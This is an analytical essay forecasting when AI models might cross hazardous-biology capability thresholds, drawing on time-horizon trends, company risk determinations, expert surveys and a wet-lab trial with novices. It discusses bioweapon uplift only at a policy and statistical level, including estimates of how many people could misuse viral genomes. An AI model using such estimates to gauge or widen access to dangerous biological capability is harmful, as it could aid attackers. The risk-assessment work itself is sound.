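Most safeguards on a model depend on its developer controlling it, and the developer loses that control once anyone can download the model's weights. In AISI's cyber tests, open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, and on *BixBench3* an open-weight model scored within two points of the leader.

Nobody has shown that open-weight models trail closed ones by a similar delay in hazardous biology. If they do, vetted access restricts a new capability for about half a year. The US screening policy takes full effect about eleven months after publication, so a closed model released on the day the White House published the policy could have an open-weight equivalent before the rules fully apply.

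Developers publish many design tools openly from the start. Chan and colleagues cite a study of 57 leading tools in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. The more dangerous tools were no harder to obtain than the others. Tools could become less open as companies train their best ones on private data. Teran notes that keeping tools private may prevent some misuse, but also makes it harder for outsiders to know what the tools can do.

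How much danger an open model adds is a separate question, which Chan and colleagues regard as unresolved. Releasing the model changes little if an attacker could find the same information in published papers.

### Why attacks are rare, and whether that could change

Peppin and colleagues made the sceptical case by looking at the whole process, from a person's intention to the release of a pathogen. In the studies they reviewed, language models gave no statistically significant help with planning an attack compared with the internet alone. They also knew of no study that tested whether better information made the later stages more likely to succeed. They concluded that AI was a future rather than an immediate risk.

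Their evidence on information is now out of date, because 2025 models helped novices substantially with computational biology tasks. Their point about later stages has held up better, since the Active Site trial found no clear gain in lab work.

Sceptics also point to how rare deadly biological attacks have been. Olvera reports in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* that the 2001 anthrax letters are the only bioterrorist attack since the 1980s to have killed anyone. Besides being difficult to make, biological weapons are slow, hard to aim and likely to harm the attacker's own side, so most people who want to cause harm do better with bombs or guns. AI makes other kinds of attack easier too, so it gives them little reason to switch to biological weapons.

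Biological attacks may be rare partly because few people have both the motive and the skill. The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, and hardly any of these people want to kill at random. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that AI will give that skill to people who do. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) argues that language models already provide meaningful technical guidance throughout pathogen engineering. Written tests support that claim better than laboratory trials do.

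Past cases fit both views. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill many people and made a nerve agent, but its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 when it might have killed hundreds. Sceptics can point to how much went wrong after production, while others can ask whether a capable AI adviser would have prevented those mistakes. There have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, too few to show whether lack of knowledge is what usually stops people.

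Estimates of how many people could misuse viral genomes depend heavily on assumptions about skill, equipment and the chance of working unnoticed. Olvera collected two such estimates. Matt Sharkey of RAND put the number in American universities at 6,000 to 10,000, while Michael Montague, a biosecurity researcher, used stricter assumptions and arrived at 40 to 70 people.

Sharkey assumed that only about a third of those with the technical skills and equipment would work out the right approach unaided. If AI showed all of them the right approach, his figure would triple. Montague assumed that one person in ten had the necessary know-how, so perfect advice would raise his figure tenfold, to between 400 and 700. His limits on equipment and unsupervised access would still exclude 999 of every 1,000 people he started with.

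Neither estimate includes motive. If one person in a million wanted to carry out such an attack, a group of 10,000 capable people would have about a 1% chance of including one, while a group of a million would include one on average. AI would have to overcome more than a lack of knowledge to make that many people capable. But one in a million is only an illustration, and the true share could rise if such attacks began to look feasible.

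## Turning a trend into a threshold date

Someone who only wants to know when a model will reach a capability threshold can leave out attackers' motives, materials and money. They still have to convert hours of software work into a date, and the usual way is this formula:

date = today + doubling time × log₂(required horizon / present horizon)

The number of doublings still needed is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the threshold horizon to the current one. If the best model has a 16-hour horizon and the threshold requires 128 hours, the horizon has to double three times, which takes a year at four months per doubling.

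METR's data give the present horizon and the doubling time. The required horizon is the software horizon at which a model would also cross the biological threshold. Nobody has measured it, and it accounts for most of the uncertainty in the date.

### How uncertain the required horizon is

A forecaster first has to decide how much unaided work the threshold represents. A working day (8 hours) and a working month (167 hours) are both defensible, and they differ by a factor of 21.

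The forecaster also has to decide how reliable the model must be. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether organisations will build software instead of buying it, lists METR's highest time-horizon estimate as 17.4 hours at 50% success. The same model's horizon at 80% success is 3.1 hours. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore raises the requirement 5.6-fold, which moves the threshold date back ten months if the horizon doubles every four months.

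The threshold date also depends on the lag between biology and software, which could be zero or as large as the 50-fold gap that METR found for computer use.

Multiplying the three ranges gives a factor of almost 6,000, but reaching the extremes of that range would require every judgement to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined range is about 190-fold. A hundredfold uncertainty is therefore a fairly modest assumption. It equals 6.6 doublings, which take about 27 months if each doubling takes four months and 47 months if each takes seven.

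The recent growth rate is much better known. Malo and colleagues refitted METR's data for models since 2023 and found a doubling time of 129 days, with a 95% interval of 102 to 154 days. Over 6.6 doublings, the two ends of that interval give dates about 11 months apart. The interval doesn't account for changes in the trend, so a forecaster should try a wider range of doubling times.

### A worked example

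Suppose a forecaster starts in April 2026 with a present horizon of 16 hours, a doubling time of four months and a required horizon of 200 hours, or five working weeks. The threshold is 3.6 doublings away, so the trend would reach it in about 15 months, around the middle of 2027. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the other two at these values.

| Input | Range | Months until the threshold | Difference |
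|---|---|---|---|
| Present horizon | 32 to 8 hours | 11 to 19 | 8 months |
| Doubling time | 3 to 7 months | 11 to 26 | 15 months |
| Required horizon | 20 to 2,000 hours | 1 to 28 | 27 months |

The threshold date depends most on the required horizon. Even if a forecaster knew the present horizon and the doubling time exactly, the estimated date would still span more than two years. The present horizon matters least, because an error of a factor of two shifts the date by only one doubling time.

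Changing all three inputs together gives a much wider range of dates for the first model to cross the threshold, from two months before the starting date with the fastest value of each input to late 2030 with the slowest.

The doubling time matters more for distant thresholds. If the threshold requires a horizon of 2,000 hours, or a working year, seven doublings remain. The forecast is 21 months at the fastest rate and 49 at the slowest, a difference of 28 months. At that distance, the growth rate is about as important as the required horizon.

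### A forecast from 2025

*AI and Biological Risk*, a post from the second half of 2025, used this method and made predictions that can now be checked. It judged that models could already help experts with known biological weapons. It expected them to help novices with known weapons by late 2025, experts with new weapons by late 2026, and novices with new weapons by early 2028.

Only the late-2026 forecast relied on METR's trend. The post started from GPT-5, released in August 2025 with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Eight hours was roughly two doublings away, so at four months per doubling, models would reach it around April 2026. (The unrounded figure, 1.8 doublings, gives mid-March.) The post then assumed that the 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon, which adds two more doublings, so models would complete eight-hour tasks reliably around December 2026.

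The software forecast did well. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, two months before the forecast date for eight hours. Its 80% horizon was only about a tenth of that, not the quarter the post had assumed, so its reliability lagged further behind. But the April model in Malo and colleagues' data had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. At four months per doubling, that would reach eight hours by about the end of September, somewhat ahead of the December forecast.

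The step from software to biology had much less support. The post argues that it "seems reasonable" for a model to help experts substantially once it can do complex eight-hour tasks fairly reliably, because it could then automate much of their work cheaply and quickly. It gives no biological evidence for choosing eight hours rather than 80 or 800. By the same arithmetic, a threshold of 80 hours would have moved the forecast from December 2026 to January 2028, and 800 hours to early 2029. The post itself calls measures like METR's "at best very weak proxies" for biological capabilities.

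### Whether the forecast was wrong

Anthropic's judgements are the obvious way to test the post, which treated helping experts with new weapons as equivalent to reaching Anthropic's CBRN-4 threshold. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 under the safeguards for the lower threshold, CBRN-3. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with that decision but thought the process behind it was breaking down.

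In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, the successor to CBRN-4, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, "with some uncertainty", and about Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. It released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and thezvi writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that this model did not trigger CB-2 either. Anthropic therefore appears not to have declared any model over this upper threshold by then.

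By these judgements, the software forecast came true, but the biological forecast still had not with only weeks of 2026 left. However, the post's forecast was for the 2025 version of the threshold, which was about substantial help for state programmes, whereas CB-2 is about replacing a world-leading specialist.

Anthropic's other statements suggest that a model may have met the older test. In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That is close to the 2025 wording, although a well-resourced group is not necessarily a state programme. The forecast of late 2026 was about six months too late if the two wordings are equivalent, but too early by an unknown amount if CB-2 is the right test.

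A negative judgement gives only a lower limit on the required horizon. If the software trend continued after April, the best 80% horizon in November was about ten hours, so reliable work on eight-hour software tasks was probably not enough for CB-2. The true requirement could be 15 hours or 1,500.

The reasons for the judgements also raise doubts about using hours at all. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports gains in coding and long professional tasks, with results that match or exceed those of Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations. Yet Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1. Software performance therefore improved without the biological progress needed for CB-2, though this is only one comparison between models released three weeks apart.

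In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2, teams of experts used the model on two research scenarios, one about bacteriophages and one about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

Fifteen working days is about 120 hours, most of a working month. But no team's report scored above three out of ten for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited papers only loosely related to the problem. A model can apparently save experts weeks of work without supplying the judgement that CB-2 is about. If judgement improves separately from the amount of work a model can do, no required horizon will predict CB-2 well.

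The estimate nearly doubled in seven weeks, from 8.4 to 15 days, which is much faster than the software trend. Extending this rise would be a mistake because it consists of only two estimates by graders. But it shows that researchers could build a biological series measured in human time if they kept the scenarios and grading the same for each model.

### Why declared dates are poor data

Companies declare a threshold crossed when they can no longer rule a capability out, which can happen long before anyone shows that a model has it. A forecaster who estimates the required horizon from the software horizon at the time of earlier declarations may therefore set it too low.

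In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, for example, access to the model made participants' plans for acquiring weapons 2.53 times as good, about half the fivefold improvement that Anthropic had set as the sign of significant risk. Anthropic still wrote that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" and applied the ASL-3 safeguards, the stricter set that went with CBRN-3, as a precaution.

OpenAI did much the same. In April 2025, it described its systems as "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". That summer, it treated its ChatGPT agent and then GPT-5 as High in biology, while stating that it had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

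One reason for this caution is that models had overtaken experts on most biology benchmarks. Companies could therefore no longer rule out risks by pointing to low scores, as one of the Active Site trial's organisers explains for METR.

The table lists the main public judgements on biology.

| Date | Model | Novice threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic could not rule it out | Not reached |
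| July and August 2025 | ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 | OpenAI treated both as High | Not declared |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Likely crossed | Not declared |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Treated as crossed | Not reached, but "much less clear" |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Crossed | Not reached, "with some uncertainty" |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Treated as crossed | Not reached |
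| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | No change reported | Not reached |

Depending on which wording counts, Anthropic's models reached the novice threshold in May 2025, April 2026 or September 2026. The best software horizon was between one hour and 2 hours 17 minutes in May 2025, and about 17 hours in April 2026. Using the declarations to calibrate the required horizon could therefore give answers that differ about tenfold, which is more than a year of progress. *AI and Biological Risk* forecast that the threshold would be reached in late 2025, which was either several months too late or several months too early.

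Forecasters faced the same ambiguity. The post quotes a question on whether Anthropic would announce before the end of 2025 that one of its systems was ASL-3. Forecasters gave this a 37% chance months after Anthropic had applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. They presumably doubted that applying safeguards as a precaution would count as such an announcement.

Anthropic has also changed how it reports its judgements. According to *Section 2*, hugobowne's unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview system card, the 2026 version of Anthropic's policy puts less emphasis on whether a model is above or below a threshold and more on overall risk. The August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for both novel weapons and automated AI research among the changes since the previous report.

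Under this approach, Anthropic can tighten its safeguards without declaring a threshold crossed. In September 2026, it said its 2025 models had been well below the level needed to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it could not "make that same assurance" about its current models. WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* reports that Anthropic had therefore restricted a wide range of research with both peaceful and harmful uses. Its earlier safeguards were mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons.

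In both 2025 and 2026, Anthropic added protections while unsure whether a model had reached a threshold. A list of the dates when companies declared a threshold reached would probably count only the 2025 case as a crossing, although the evidence was similarly inconclusive in both. The dates when companies introduced new safeguards might be a more consistent record, but they reflect companies' caution as well as their models' capability.

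The pace of testing also affects the dates. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, says Anthropic depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test it found was from May 2026. A company that needs experts and graders for each judgement can't test every version, so a model may have a capability for some time before a test detects it.

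thezvi agreed that Mythos 5.2 did not reach CB-2 but complained that Anthropic had not stated what score would have changed the decision. Without that score, an outside forecaster has to predict Anthropic's judgement as well as the model's ability. Forecasters have even less evidence about OpenAI's upper biological threshold, because its Critical declaration in September 2026 concerned cybersecurity.

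### What experts expected from the virology test

Forecasters can also ask specialists directly instead of using the software trend. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. One question was when a model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

Most participants expected this after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, o3 had already done it by April 2025, within months of the survey and more than five years earlier than most participants expected. Models had probably also reached another of the survey's milestones, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. Most experts had expected the capabilities in the survey to arrive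 between 2030 and 2040.

Survey respondents also estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the top virology team. The generalists' median rose less, from 0.38% to 0.7%. Both groups gave their highest estimates for a scenario in which models also helped with attack planning and getting DNA, and enabled 10% of non-experts to make influenza virus. The medians were 2.3% for experts and 3% for generalists.

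The risk is not necessarily 1.5% a year now, even though the condition has been met. The experts gave that figure for a result they expected years later. They may have imagined a model that was also much better at everything else, or one that had been available to attackers for longer.

A later survey suggests that the test result mattered less than the experts had thought. In the second half of 2025, after o3 had matched the virologists, Parry and colleagues asked 77 people about a similar outbreak in 2028, and their median estimate was again 0.3%. The mix of participants was different, so this isn't a strict comparison, but if reaching the milestone had raised the perceived risk fivefold, the second survey should probably have shown some of that increase.

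*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a similar relative increase from a lower starting point. It uses historical cases and expert judgement to estimate the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. The estimate would rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped significantly with planning. The report equates this increase with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies roughly two million deaths per epidemic. The agreement between such estimates supports them only modestly, because they all depend heavily on expert opinion and there are few real attacks to check them against.

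Experts thought safeguards could offset most of the increase in risk. Their median risk estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but 0.4% if companies also prevented jailbreaks and the law required suppliers to screen DNA orders and customers.

### What forecasters expected from the wet-lab trial

Forecasts of the Active Site trial were wrong in the opposite direction. Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how many novices would complete the three core tasks.

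| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical respondent expected access to models to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no clear benefit. Specialist knowledge didn't help respondents predict the level of success. Virologists overestimated novices the most, perhaps because experienced people forget how hard the basic steps are. The superforecasters came closest on both groups, and that ranking held in more than three-quarters of Parry and colleagues' random resamples of the data. But with only 17 virologists, the differences between the groups of respondents could be due to chance.

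The virologists came closest to predicting how much AI would add, although they were the most wrong about what novices can do. Their medians imply that models would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling.

After learning the results, 65 people answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 most accurate forecasters, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. These changes are small for such a surprising result, but they are consistent with the respondents' view that even a future trial in which models raised success from 5% to 25% would raise the risk only from 0.3% to 0.7%.

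Specialists and superforecasters thus underestimated how well models would do on a written test and overestimated how well people using models would do in the laboratory. The sensible correction is to expect high test scores sooner and to allow a longer, separately estimated delay before models help novices in a laboratory, because moving every date in the same direction can't correct both errors.

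The respondents' next predictions may be wrong in a new way. For a repeat of Active Site's trial with 2026 models, their median forecast for the group with models was 7%, and the middle half of forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%. For 2030 the median was 11%. In a group of 77 people, the range from 6% to 7.5% spans about one person, while chance would typically move the result by about three percentage points. The close agreement therefore shows that respondents had converged after seeing the same result, but it is little evidence of how accurate they will be.

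An 11% success rate would mean eight or nine people completing the core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group of 2025. A repeat study of the same size could not reliably distinguish that increase from no effect. The respondents made these forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues reported that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that had spoiled participants' designs, so the 7% could easily be too low.
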